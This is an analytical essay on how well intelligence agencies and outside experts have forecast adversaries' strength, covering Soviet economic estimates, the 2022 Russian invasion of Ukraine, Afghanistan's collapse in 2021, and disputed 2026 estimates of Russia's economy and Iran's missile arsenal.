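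CIA analysts did less well on oil. In March 1977 the agency predicted that Soviet oil production would peak at 550–600 million tons a year no later than the early 1980s, and then drop sharply. Production was 616 million tons in 1983 and 624 million in 1987. The problems that analysts had identified, such as water seeping into the wells, did eventually bring production down. But the analysts had underestimated the reserves, and had not expected planners to move so much money to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. People writing about the general decline of the Soviet system can easily forget that its leaders could still fix one urgent problem by throwing resources at it.

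### The end of the Soviet Union

The CIA's early forecasts of Soviet politics were poor. In a July 1984 paper, its analysts judged it unlikely that the economic slowdown would lead by 1990 to widespread unrest, real liberalisation or leaders with very different foreign policy aims. Noren admits that the paper was wrong in most respects. In 1985 the intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that the country's troubles would not threaten the Kremlin's control for the next five years "and for the foreseeable future". Berkowitz and Richelson stress that the five-year period ended just before the collapse in 1991, but they ignore the words "for the foreseeable future".

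In 1979 Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director under President Carter, told Congress that low growth in the mid-1980s could squeeze Soviet resources until "something has to give". But in 1991 he wrote of the "enormity of this failure to forecast the magnitude of the Soviet crisis", and said that neither he nor the analysts had ever concluded that something had to give. Andrew Marshall and Abram Shulsky think the numbers of the 1970s gave no sense of crisis, whatever words went with them. Trachtenberg thinks the meaning of Turner's testimony is plain. I find it hard to see a forecast of collapse in a warning that resources "could" be squeezed, though the warning did identify the pressure Gorbachev would face.

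The collapse also depended on events that no economic estimate could have predicted. MacEachin points out that Konstantin Chernenko might have lived longer, and that the Moscow party boss Viktor Grishin might have succeeded him instead of Gorbachev. Becker adds that the economy needed reforms that could bring down the system, and nobody could know when a leader willing to take that risk would appear. These are fair excuses for missing the date, but not for the confidence of 1985, because analysts who believed that the economy could not recover without dangerous reforms had good reason to give political upheaval a higher probability.

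The warnings improved after Gorbachev began his reforms. In July 1987 CIA analysts wrote that the party might turn against the reforms and remove him. In 1989 most of the intelligence agencies still expected the regime to survive the next two years, but the CIA disagreed, arguing that the situation was not manageable. By November 1990 the agencies agreed that "the Soviet Union as we have known it is finished", and in April 1991 the CIA warned that a coup attempt was possible, four months before one took place. According to Gates, the earlier warnings had some effect as early as September 1989, when the White House set up a small secret group under Condoleezza Rice, its director of Soviet affairs, to plan for Gorbachev's fall.

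## Forecasts tested by combat in Ukraine and Afghanistan

Combat tests an appraisal of military strength quickly and publicly. Economists still disagree about the size of the Soviet economy, but by April 2022 it was clear that Russia had not taken Kyiv in three days. Within eight months, first in Afghanistan and then in Ukraine, combat exposed two large errors by American forecasters, who had expected the Afghan army to last longer than it did and the Ukrainian army to collapse within weeks.

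### What officials and analysts expected of Russia

From late 2021, American and British intelligence agencies detected signs of a possible Russian invasion of Ukraine and published their warnings. Most outside experts thought an invasion unlikely. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a 2023 survey of their forecasts, found that most had expected Russia's leaders to avoid war because it would bring heavy losses, sanctions and isolation. They were right about these consequences, but President Vladimir Putin was more willing to take risks than they had assumed, and his officials had told him what he wanted to hear.

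The agencies therefore judged Putin's intentions well, although intentions are usually harder to estimate than capabilities, but they misjudged how the invasion would unfold. About two weeks before it began, reporters learned that General Mark Milley, America's most senior officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Senator Angus King later recalled a briefing that predicted Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Analysts outside government made similar forecasts, and one told NBC that the conflict could be "basically over in a day or so".

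| Expected before the invasion | Situation after ten weeks |
|---|---|
| Russian troops surround or take Kyiv within days | They had left the Kyiv region by early April |
| Missiles and aircraft cripple Ukraine's air defences at the outset | The defences still worked, and Russia did not control the air |
| Ukraine's army loses in weeks and an insurgency follows | The army was counterattacking near Kharkiv |
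| People in the mainly Russian-speaking east put up little resistance | Kharkiv had held, and troops in Mariupol were still fighting |
| Russian troops advance quickly from Crimea | They took Kherson in the first week |

The British government estimated in late April that about 15,000 Russian soldiers had died and that Russia had lost at least 530 tanks. Russia did take a lot of land, holding 27 percent of Ukraine at the peak, including the areas it had controlled since 2014. Russian planners had made much the same mistake as the Americans. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The misfortunes of war*, they assumed they could subdue the country in ten days.

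### Cohen and O'Brien's study

The most thorough criticism of the forecasters is *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* by the military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 publications, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media outlets, and sorted them by their claims about the Russian military, the Ukrainian military and the likely course of a war. They then discussed the results in three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials.

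The paper found that the consensus among analysts rested on assumptions that reforms begun in 2008 had given Russia a modern, largely professional army, that fighting in Syria had seasoned it, and that its air force would quickly dominate the sky. Analysts also expected Ukraine to be too corrupt and divided to resist for long. Between 10 and 20 people, nearly all specialists on Russia, dominated the discussion. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that looked at a possible war from Ukraine's side.

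Cohen and O'Brien also complain that analysts seldom explained how they reached their conclusions. Some relied on numbers, others on doctrine, combat experience or politics, yet nearly all reached the same one. They treated Russia's rehearsed exercises as evidence of skill while discounting Ukrainians' eight years of fighting in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed forces had seized territory in 2014.

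Finally, they argue that pessimism did harm by discouraging governments from arming Ukraine. In January 2022 two analysts wrote in Foreign Policy that Western weapons would make no difference. Another told a British parliamentary committee that Ukraine would lose a conventional fight even with very capable weapons.

### The replies

The main defence of the specialists, Renz's *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), came out a year before the study and responded to articles Cohen and O'Brien had written in 2022. Renz argues that politicians, generals and pundits created the image of an unbeatable Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014. Specialists had kept warning against that image. Tor Bukkvoll, a Norwegian analyst, wrote in 2016 that overestimation was now the greater danger. Others reported desertions, supply problems and weak industry. In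 *Assessing Russia's Reorganized and Rearmed Military* (2017), Keir Giles wrote that Western assessments reached widely different conclusions.

Renz also denies that the specialists agreed on a quick Russian victory. Both sides cite Michael Kofman, one of the best-known American specialists, in support. Renz quotes his warning that nobody could predict how the war would end after Russia's first move. Cohen and O'Brien quote his claim, in a January 2022 article, that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily and that the real question was whether it could make lasting political gains. These statements are compatible. Many specialists doubted that Russia could hold and govern Ukraine, but far fewer doubted that it could beat the Ukrainian army.

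Cohen and O'Brien seem to be right on that narrower point. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* surveyed the experts for a different purpose, and many in its sample stressed the costs of war to Russia. Even so, it found that the experts did not think Ukraine was likely to stop an advance on Kyiv.

Cohen and O'Brien's choice of evidence is open to criticism. They looked for prominent statements after they knew the outcome, and after both had publicly blamed the experts. They support their claim of consensus with quotations rather than a count of who predicted what. Peter Rutland, a political scientist, reports in *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024) that critics accuse them of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. That may be a reason to check their selection, but the quoted forecasts are real,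 and several come from leading institutions.

Christopher Dougherty, a former Pentagon adviser, offers a different defence in *Strange Debacle* (2022). He argues that analysts expected Russian commanders to follow their own doctrine, but the commanders did not. The basic unit was supposed to be the battalion tactical group, about 800 troops with infantry, armour, artillery and air defence, but in their worst defeats the Russians sent small units forward without such support. They also had no single commander for the whole invasion. He thinks a limited attack on the Donbas by troops who had trained for it might still have failed, but would not have looked so ridiculous.

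Cohen and O'Brien reply that a better plan would not have fixed the supply problems or the tactics that exposed armoured columns to ambush. They found no evidence that Russian generals had objected to attacking in so many places at once. Later events partly tested Dougherty's idea. From April, Russia concentrated on the Donbas, relied on artillery and advanced slowly. By then it had lost many of its best units, so we can't tell from this what a limited attack in February would have achieved. In any case, an appraisal of how Russia would perform has to include how its leaders plan.

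### Equipment, supplies and command

The counts of Russian troops and equipment were fairly accurate, but analysts compared the wrong ones. In a foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, which the National Institute for Public Policy reprints, the historian Hew Strachan criticises the habit of starting from national totals. By those totals, Russia had more than four times as many active troops as Ukraine, but only some of Russia's troops were near the border.

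| Comparison | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active-duty troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 |
| Russian force near the border and Ukraine's army | 150,000–175,000 | 150,000 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Russian strike force and Ukraine's army | At most 100,000 | 150,000 | At most 0.7 |

Even the last ratio doesn't explain what happened at Kyiv, because Ukraine had most of its best troops in the east. A report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, later put Russia's local advantage north of the capital at about 12 to 1. Strachan writes that Russia never achieved local superiority of even 3 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. If the institute is right, an analyst who knew the exact size and position of both armies would still have expected Kyiv to fall.

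Russia had 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. Russian pilots had flown about 9,000 missions in Syria, mostly against ground targets, and some analysts took this as proof of skill. A RAND commentary in January 2022 noted that the pilots had little experience flying through hostile air defences, but still predicted that they would probably overwhelm Ukraine's. Suppressing those defences required planning and coordination that the missions in Syria had not tested.

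*A Potemkin Military*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes how Cold War planners at NATO took some of the performance figures in their models from the Soviets' own claims. If Soviet sources said a motorised rifle regiment advanced 20 kilometres a day, the model used that rate.

Intangible qualities don't explain the whole forecasting failure, because analysts also neglected Ukrainian strengths they could easily have counted. By 2019 Ukraine had added five artillery brigades and a regiment, doubling its number of artillery battalions. New software had cut its gunners' deployment time by 80 percent. The Royal United Services Institute credits massed fire from two artillery brigades, more than anti-tank missiles, with stopping the attack on Kyiv.

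Few analysts studied Russian supply lines in detail. One who did, the American officer Alex Vershinin, calculated in War on the Rocks in November 2021 that the Russian army had too few trucks to supply an offensive more than about 90 miles from its depots. He was right about the weakness, but Kyiv is less than 65 miles from Belarus, so his calculation didn't clearly rule out a quick advance on the capital. The columns also suffered from blocked roads, ambushes and poor preparation, none of which was due to the shortage of trucks.

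Russian command was worse than most forecasters had assumed. *Armies and Autocrats*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes Putin as having few confidants, a defence minister with no military background, and the power to dismiss his top commanders at will. Mark Galeotti, a British expert on Russia's security services, had reported in 2016 that their officers slanted intelligence to please Putin. Analysts who knew this could have foreseen that Russia might go to war on bad information, though probably not that its soldiers would learn of the invasion at the last moment.

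### Corruption and the will to fight

Analysts often mentioned corruption when they wrote about Ukraine but seldom when they wrote about the Russian army. In a 2020 article arguing that the army had recovered dramatically, The Economist reported that Russian prosecutors had charged 2,800 military officials with corruption the previous year. Renz attributes this to a lack of reliable data on a problem specialists knew about. The lack of data explains why they had no estimate of corruption's effects, but not why they were readier to draw conclusions about Ukraine.

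Corruption alone is a poor predictor of military performance, since Ukraine had plenty of it and fought well. Russia had also succeeded in Crimea and Syria despite weaknesses such as stolen fuel and bad leadership. These weaknesses matter more when an army has to supply itself over long distances under enemy fire.

The will to fight is the readiness of soldiers and civilians to keep resisting at the risk of their lives. Useful evidence about it was available before Russia's invasion. In a December 2021 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, about a third of Ukrainians said they would resist an invasion with weapons, and more than a fifth said they would join civil resistance. People may not do what they tell a pollster, but even if only one in ten of those who promised armed resistance had followed through, Ukraine would have gained about a million fighters.

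Western officers had trained Ukrainian troops since 2014, but Strachan writes that Britain treated its trainers' reports as records of defence cooperation and did not use them to judge how ready Ukraine was. Two retired American generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, were among the most optimistic commentators. CNN reported in May 2022 that the State Department's intelligence bureau had also judged Ukraine's ability to resist more accurately than the other agencies, but its view did not prevail.

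Morale is hard to measure, and Dougherty makes a fair point that judgements about a people's fighting spirit can also slide into racial stereotypes, as German estimates of the Soviet Union did in 1941. However, a forecaster who leaves the will to fight out of an estimate still makes an assumption about it. In 2022 many analysts in effect assumed that Russian soldiers would carry out their orders and that many Ukrainians would accept defeat.

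### How a forecast of defeat can reduce aid

Governments deciding whether to arm a country want to know whether it will survive long enough to use the weapons. If they expect it to lose in two weeks, there is no point in sending equipment that takes two months to learn, and they may fear that the enemy will capture it. The forecast then makes defeat more likely, because the country has fewer weapons to fight with.

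This loop can also hide the forecasters' error. Suppose a threatened country has a 30 percent chance of surviving without aid and a 60 percent chance with it, and its allies send aid only if they think it will give the country at least an even chance. If their analysts wrongly put the chance with aid at 40 percent, the allies send nothing. In a hundred such cases, about 30 countries survive, so the analysts' pessimism seems justified. Aid would have saved about 30 more, but nobody can observe this because no aid was sent.

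Ukraine exposed the error by surviving the first weeks mostly with its own forces and largely Soviet-era equipment. It had some Western help, including American anti-tank missiles, 2,000 more from Britain in January 2022, and years of training. Much larger deliveries followed once it was clear Ukraine would not collapse. Russian leaders had made a similar mistake about the West. According to American officials, Putin doubted that Western governments would respond forcefully, and his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said nobody could have predicted such harsh sanctions. As in 1941, the invader expected a short campaign and paid too little attention to the help its victim might get in a longer one.

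It is harder to say how much the pessimism reduced or delayed aid. Senator King suggested that a more accurate estimate would have brought more help sooner, but Renz notes that this is difficult to verify. Western governments also feared that Russia would retaliate, a reason to limit aid that doesn't depend on expecting Ukraine to lose. Courtney (2024), in *Upping the Ante on Western Weapons Could End the Stalemate in Ukraine*, argued that this fear was exaggerated too, because Ukrainian successes such as the sinking of the cruiser Moskva had not provoked the feared response.

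The loop also matters less if extra weapons would have changed little. Dimino (2024) argues in *No Silver Bullet* that more aid alone was unlikely to be decisive because Ukraine lacked the soldiers to use it to retake lost territory. That argument is reasonable for an offensive in 2024, after two years of losses, but it has little bearing on aid in early 2022, when the question was whether Ukraine could keep fighting and the country had far more volunteers than modern weapons.

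### Afghanistan in 2021

In Afghanistan, American forecasters overestimated a friendly army. The United States had spent almost 20 years and nearly $90 billion building the Afghan security forces. In July 2021 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress set up, published the forces' reported strength as 300,699. President Biden compared 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban, and thought the Taliban were highly unlikely to take over the whole country.

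About 118,000 of the 300,699 were police. Others existed only on the payroll so that commanders could collect their wages, and SIGAR had warned about these "ghost soldiers" for years. After the collapse, the former finance minister Khalid Payenda told the BBC that the true total might have been only a sixth of the official one, or about 50,000, which is fewer than the Taliban had. His figure is not reliable, because he was a member of the defeated government blaming its generals. But even if it is much too low, comparing 300,000 with 75,000 was badly misleading.

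In March 2021, American newspapers reported that intelligence analysts thought the Taliban could take over within two or three years if American troops left without a political settlement. By June, the reported forecast was that the government could fall six to twelve months after the withdrawal. On about 10 August, officials spoke of a collapse within 90 days. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. Each revision shortened the forecast, but even the last one overestimated how long the government would survive.

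SIGAR explained the collapse in two reports, an interim one in May 2022 and *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* in February 2023. In the interim report, it identified the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the single most important cause. Afghan soldiers had come to rely on American air support, and American strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. The Afghan air force could not keep its aircraft in service for more than a few months without foreign maintenance contractors. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders and often favoured loyalists.

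More than 60,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in the war, so it is unfair to say that Afghans simply would not fight. Many soldiers and police gave up in 2021 because they had no supplies and believed that nobody would come to help them. A commander's decision to hold out depends partly on whether he thinks neighbouring posts will, so once a few districts had surrendered, each further surrender made the next more likely. In Ukraine, people could see that President Volodymyr Zelensky had stayed in Kyiv and that others were resisting, which probably made them more likely to resist too.

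It is hard to forecast how long an army will keep fighting, even with good access to it. Americans had paid, trained and fought beside the Afghan army for two decades, although they could see less of it as advisers left. Jonathan Schroden, an American military analyst, came closer in a net assessment published in January 2021. He compared the two sides' size, resources, outside support and cohesion, and concluded that the Taliban would have a slight military advantage after an American withdrawal, and that this advantage would probably grow. He identified how a small advantage could become a rout, but didn't predict when it would happen.

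Forecasters overestimated the Afghan army's will to fight and underestimated the Ukrainian army's. In both cases, they overrated the side with more troops and aircraft on paper. Some analysts were already dismissing Ukraine's chances in 2017, so the shock of Kabul's fall in 2021 can't fully explain the pessimism about Ukraine, though it may have made forecasters too gloomy about the next American partner.

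There may also have been a real difference between the two partner armies. *Military Assistance to Ukraine Is a Rare Success*, a RAND commentary, credits the Americans with pushing for institutional reform in Ukraine before supplying advanced weapons. But Ukraine was also defending itself against a foreign invader, so the programme doesn't account for the whole difference.

### The intelligence chiefs' review

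American intelligence chiefs admitted part of the error within weeks. In March 2022 Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because they seemed less ready than they should have been, and he called this a bad assessment on his part. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said the agencies had predicted the invasion better than they had predicted the Russian military's difficulties.

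At another hearing, in May, King pressed Berrier on the forecast for Kyiv. Berrier insisted that the agencies had done a great job overall and had concentrated on the Russian forces. King replied that they had overestimated those too. Haines distinguished the will to fight from the capacity to fight and said both were hard to analyse. The agencies had begun reviewing how they judged both, in light of Afghanistan as well as Ukraine, and were looking at different methods.

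Such a review might easily not have happened. A veteran analyst observes in CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* that the public hears little when analysts fail to foresee something favourable to the United States. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong*, argue that excessive pessimism can do as much harm as excessive optimism. Dougherty disagrees and defends the old preference for overestimating an enemy. That preference suits a government planning its own defence better than one deciding whether to help another country, because the country that doesn't get the help is then the one harmed by the overestimate.

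### What one war can prove

A forecast that Kyiv "could" fall in 72 hours gives no probability, so Kyiv's survival can't strictly refute it. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see the less likely outcome happen. Cohen and O'Brien answer that analysts who believed war was so uncertain should have sounded less sure beforehand. Their argument is good against analysts who wrote that Russia "would" win, but weaker against those who wrote only that it could.

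The outcome of one war is still evidence about whom to trust, and a single surprise should lower an expert's standing without necessarily destroying it. Suppose one analyst gave Russia a 90 percent chance of a quick victory and another gave it 50 percent, so that Ukraine's chance of survival was 10 percent according to the first and 50 percent according to the second. After Ukraine survived, someone who had trusted the two equally should favour the second by five to one. But someone who had trusted the first by nine to one should still lean slightly towards the first, with about 64 percent confidence.

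A war also tests many smaller claims. Russia failed to control the air or take Kharkiv, as well as failing to take Kyiv. Together these failures are much stronger evidence of a faulty appraisal than Kyiv's survival alone, though they are not fully independent, because the same bad plan contributed to several of them. Some defenders of the forecasts point to Hostomel airport near Kyiv, where Ukrainian troops delayed a Russian airborne landing for a day. If those troops had failed, Russian columns might have reached the government. That could excuse the forecast about Kyiv, but it doesn't explain the failures in the air and at Kharkiv.

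Russia's early failures in Ukraine are not evidence that it would keep performing as badly. In June 2022 Dougherty warned that Russia's weaknesses in supply and command would matter less when its troops were defending positions closer to home. Ukraine's failed counteroffensive of 2023 supports him. Rutland pointed out in October 2024 that Russia still held 18 percent of Ukraine, and thought historians would call Russia the winner if the war ended then. That may be a fair judgement of the war, but the forecast that Ukraine would lose in two weeks was still wrong.

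Experts remained confident after the surprise of 2022. In January 2023, Foreign Affairs asked 73 of them whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Their answers varied widely, yet 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher.

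## Rival estimates of Russia, Iran and China today

Outsiders cannot yet check their estimates of Russia's wartime economy, Iran's missile stocks or China's military spending against captured records or post-war recalculations. The best available test is to compare different people's estimates of the same thing.

### What disagreement can show

Israel's military estimated that Iran had 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war that began on 28 February 2026, while some analysts put the number at 6,000, according to the Straits Times' *US can only confirm about third of Iran’s missile arsenal destroyed*, a Reuters report. The estimates differ by 3,500, so at least one of them must be wrong by 1,750 or more.

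Agreement between estimates proves much less than disagreement does, because analysts may share a source or an assumption. The gap between their estimates doesn't include any error they share, so it sets a minimum for the largest error but no maximum.

Two estimates can also differ without either being wrong if they measure different things. The Israeli figure probably covers only missiles that can reach Israel, not the shorter-range ones aimed at the Gulf states. If so, the two analysts in the example disagree by fewer than 3,500 missiles.

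### The Russian recession of 2022

In April 2022, two months into the invasion of Ukraine, forecasters expected sanctions to push Russia into a deep recession. The table compares the forecasts in Interfax's *IMF forecasts Russian economy will shrink 8.5% in 2022* and *IMF expects Russia's GDP to fall 3.4% in 2022* (2022) with a 1.4 percent fall, the revised figure from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency.

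| Forecast for 2022 | Change in GDP | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF), January | +2.8% | 4.2 too high |
| IMF, April | −8.5% | 7.1 too low |
| Analysts polled by Interfax, April | −8.4% | 7.0 too low |
| World Bank, April | −11.2% | 9.8 too low |
| IMF, July | −6.0% | 4.6 too low |
| IMF, October | −3.4% | 2.0 too low |

The three April forecasts spanned 2.8 points, so at least one had to be wrong by 1.4 points or more, but that narrow range did not limit how wrong they could all be. All three were off by at least 7 points. The IMF's January forecast, which its economists made without knowing there would be a war, was closer.

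Russia's own central bank made the same mistake, so Western wishful thinking does not explain it. The bank expected imports to drop by about a third and household consumption by about 10 percent, according to *Major forecasts for the Russian economy anticipate a large contraction this year* (2022), a bulletin from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. Solanko, in *Why did initial estimates get Russian economic performance so wrong?*, names three assumptions that she and nearly all other forecasters got wrong. Oil prices rose so much that Russia's average export price was higher in 2022 than in 2021, even after large discounts. Fewer countries joined the sanctions than she had expected. The Russian government also quickly imposed capital controls and raised war spending, after two decades of cautious policy.

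Some of the forecasting error came from misjudging Western policy. *War Economy* (Götz 2023) points out that the sanctions left Russia's energy sector almost untouched until the end of 2022. The IMF had warned that April that the recession could be twice as deep if governments sanctioned energy.

The official GDP figures come from Rosstat, the state statistics agency, which has an interest in the result. It first put the fall in 2022 at 2.1 percent and then, as Firstpost (2023) reported, at 1.2 percent. Interfax's *Russian GDP grows 4.1% in 2024, as in 2023* (2025) reports a later revision to 1.4 percent. Rosstat has also made large revisions that embarrassed the government. BOFIT's *Rosstat releases latest quarterly GDP figures for this year* (2022) describes a revision of the fall in the second quarter of 2022 from 1.9 to 5.2 percent. Even if the true fall for the year was twice the official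 one, every April forecast was more than five percentage points too pessimistic.

Forecasts for 2023 were no better. In October 2022 the IMF expected Russian GDP to fall by 2.3 percent in 2023, but Rosstat now reports that it grew by 4.1 percent. Shelin (2026), in *Russia’s Economic Doomsayers Were Wrong. So Were the Optimists*, reviews predictions from 2022 to 2026 and finds none accurate. Analysts loyal to the government made no larger errors than independent ones.

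Solanko argues that the outcome did not show resilience, because output that rises on the state's orders is poor evidence that firms can adapt to a shock. She may be right about the long run. But for a government estimating how long Russia could keep fighting, the state's ability to keep factories running under sanctions mattered a great deal.

### Shells and missiles

Estimates of Russian arms output were also too low at first. In October 2022 Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, announced that Russia had 609 high-precision missiles left, down from 1,844 on the eve of the invasion. How long attacks can continue depends on the rate of production as well as the remaining stock, but many people took such figures to mean that the bombardment would soon have to stop. According to the Royal United Services Institute, Russia made 56 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2021 and 420 in 2023.

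Western officials told the New York Times in September 2023 that Russia was on course to make 2 million artillery shells a year, twice what Western intelligence had thought possible before the war. In February 2024 the Royal United Services Institute reported that Russian industry expected to make about 2.1 million shells that year in the two main calibres. A month later CNN reported a NATO estimate of about 3 million artillery munitions a year. In early 2026 Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated 2025 output at 7 million.

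Much of that last jump comes from counting more kinds of ammunition. The Estonian total includes 2.3 million mortar rounds, 0.8 million rounds for tanks and other armoured vehicles, and half a million rockets. That leaves 3.4 million howitzer shells, fairly close to the NATO figure for the year before. Estimators can also differ over whether to count old shells that factories have refurbished. Even the narrowest of these figures is far above the early estimates.

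### What Russia gets from abroad

Some early forecasts of Russian shortages also overlooked foreign suppliers. North Korea began sending Russia shells in 2023, and estimates of the total vary by nearly a factor of two. In July 2025 South Korean military intelligence reported that North Korea had sent more than 28,000 containers of weapons and supplies, which could hold over 12 million shells of Russia's standard calibre. That October a Ukrainian intelligence official put total deliveries at 6.5 million shells.

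The South Korean figure is the number of shells the containers could carry if every one were full of them, at about 430 per container. Satellites can photograph ships and containers, but analysts have to guess what the containers held, and some certainly held other cargo. The Ukrainian official also reported that shipments had fallen by more than half in 2025 as North Korea's stocks ran down, so even an accurate total would be a poor guide to future supply.

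Iran sold Russia Shahed attack drones and then helped it build a factory to make them. This reduced Russia's dependence on Iran well before the 2026 war, so damage to Iranian factories may not have much effect on Russian drone attacks.

China denies supplying weapons. It mainly supplies goods with both civilian and military uses, which customs records make easier to track than shells in containers. In April 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated that China supplied about 70 percent of Russia's imported machine tools and 90 percent of its imported microelectronics. Sanctions had some effect. Solanko cites a calculation that in 2023 exports to Russia of the goods most important on the battlefield were 40 percent below their pre-invasion level. But arms output can rise if the state gives military factories first claim on the imports that arrive.

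### The dispute over Russian statistics

In spring 2026 Thomas Nilsson, head of Sweden's military intelligence service, accused Russian officials of systematically manipulating economic data. According to *Svenske spionchefen*, Dagens PS's report on his interview with the Financial Times, he put inflation closer to 15 percent than to the official 5.86 percent. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had calculated that Russia's 2025 budget deficit was 41.8 percent larger than the published figure.

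An inflation error of that size would also distort real growth, which economists calculate by dividing the growth in the money value of output by the rise in prices. Suppose officials report growth of 1 percent and inflation of 5.86 percent, and the money total is right, but prices across the economy rose by 15 percent. Real output would then be 1.01 × 1.0586 / 1.15 = 0.93 of its previous level, a fall of 7 percent. A slump that deep should be obvious in employment, freight and electricity use. If it isn't, either the money totals are false too, or 15 percent is too high for the economy as a whole, though it could still be right for consumer prices, which can rise faster than others. The central bank's surveys in 2025 found that households perceived inflation of roughly 15 percent, but this is weak support for Nilsson because people in many countries perceive more inflation than statisticians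 measure.

Voronenko, in *Seven mistakes in analyzing data from Russia*, notes that in 2026 Rosstat loosened its descriptions of the goods whose prices it tracks. Its price collectors can now follow a garment without recording the fabric, or a medicine by its generic name, so a cheaper substitute can hide a price rise. Officials have also stopped publishing figures for oil and fuel production. Outsiders estimate production from tax receipts, but they need tax coefficients that the state sets.

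*Russian Economists Raise Questions Over Industrial Output Data* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that CMAKP, a research centre with government links, puts industrial output in April at 11 percent above its 2021 average, while Rosstat puts it at 14.5 percent above. CMAKP also compounded Rosstat's monthly changes over a year and got growth of 6.1 percent, although Rosstat's own annual figure was 1.9 percent. Rosstat's monthly and annual figures can't both be right, but its headline number was the lower one, so the discrepancy looks more like muddle than an attempt to deceive.

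Foreign estimates are often a weaker check than they seem. Voronenko describes IMF economists taking a Rosstat figure, adjusting it lightly and publishing the result. A research centre then processes the IMF number, and everyone cites the output as neutral. The three institutions appear to agree, but comparing their figures can't reveal an error in Rosstat's original survey, because all three share it.

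There are also good reasons to trust much of the data. Official figures showed GDP falling by 1.8 percent in January and February 2026, and President Putin publicly acknowledged the fall. Economists at the Bank of Finland still use the national accounts, though they warn about the effect of war spending on them. Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared reported growth in many countries with growth in night-time light seen from satellites, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent. If Russia overstated its growth by that much, the 4.1 percent it reported for 2023 would really have been about 3 percent, which is still a boom.

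The figures may also mislead because of what they omit. Andrey Klepach, then chief economist of Russia's state development corporation, VEB.RF, pointed out in a report that statistics on unpaid bills exclude the Defence Ministry's arrears, according to a summary by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Paying suppliers late makes the budget look healthier without anybody falsifying an entry, and this might account for part of the gap that the BND found. VEB.RF dismissed Klepach in August, two days after extracts from the report appeared in the press. Whatever the reason, other Russian economists may now be less willing to describe such problems openly.

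On this evidence, Russian officials probably overstate growth somewhat and hide some of the cost of the war. This fits the other indicators much better than a concealed slump of 7 percent does.

### A reported warning of collapse

In late August 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe made a surprise visit to Moscow. According to a Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he warned Russian leaders that military spending was leading their economy to a Soviet-style collapse. The account comes from one unnamed diplomat whose government had heard about the talks from the Americans.

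Even if the account is accurate, the warning was an argument in a negotiation. Ratcliffe reportedly wanted to persuade the Kremlin that it could not win the war economically and should not expect America to abandon Ukraine. A gloomy estimate served that purpose whether or not CIA analysts fully believed it. The reported warning also included no date or definition of collapse, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

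Antena 3 compares defence's share of the budget in Russia this year, 30 percent, with its share in the Soviet Union in 1990, 29.4 percent. This makes the two cases look more alike than they are, because the Soviet budget covered much more of the economy. Russia plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles on defence next year, about 8 percent of its 2025 GDP and roughly half the share the CIA eventually estimated for the Soviet Union. Some Russian war costs fall outside that budget line, but they would have to equal it to close the gap. Russia also has market prices and private firms, which the Soviet economy lacked. The warning could still prove right for other reasons, such as bad bank loans to arms makers or Ukrainian strikes on refineries.

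### Iran's missiles

Destroying Iran's missiles was one of the main aims of the American and Israeli attack in February 2026. On 9 March, President Trump said the remaining missiles were "down to a scatter". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026), the White House declared after a ceasefire on 8 April that the arsenal and the capacity to produce it had been "razed". In April, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones.

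| Date in 2026 | Estimator | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | US intelligence | A third of missiles certainly destroyed, another third uncertain |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half of launchers intact |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% of launchers still working |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% of missiles and mobile launchers left |
| Late May | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | A third to a half of missiles lost |
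| June | President Trump | About 21% of missile capacity left |
| November | A Western official | At least 1,700 ballistic missiles |
| November | US intelligence | 1,500–2,500 missiles |

The May assessment was reported in *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, told senators that the press reports were inaccurate but gave no figure of his own. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, objected that the 70 percent figure combined ballistic and cruise missiles. Its *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) estimates that half to two-thirds of the ballistic missiles survived. That is lower than the intelligence figure but much closer to it than to the White House's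 claim.

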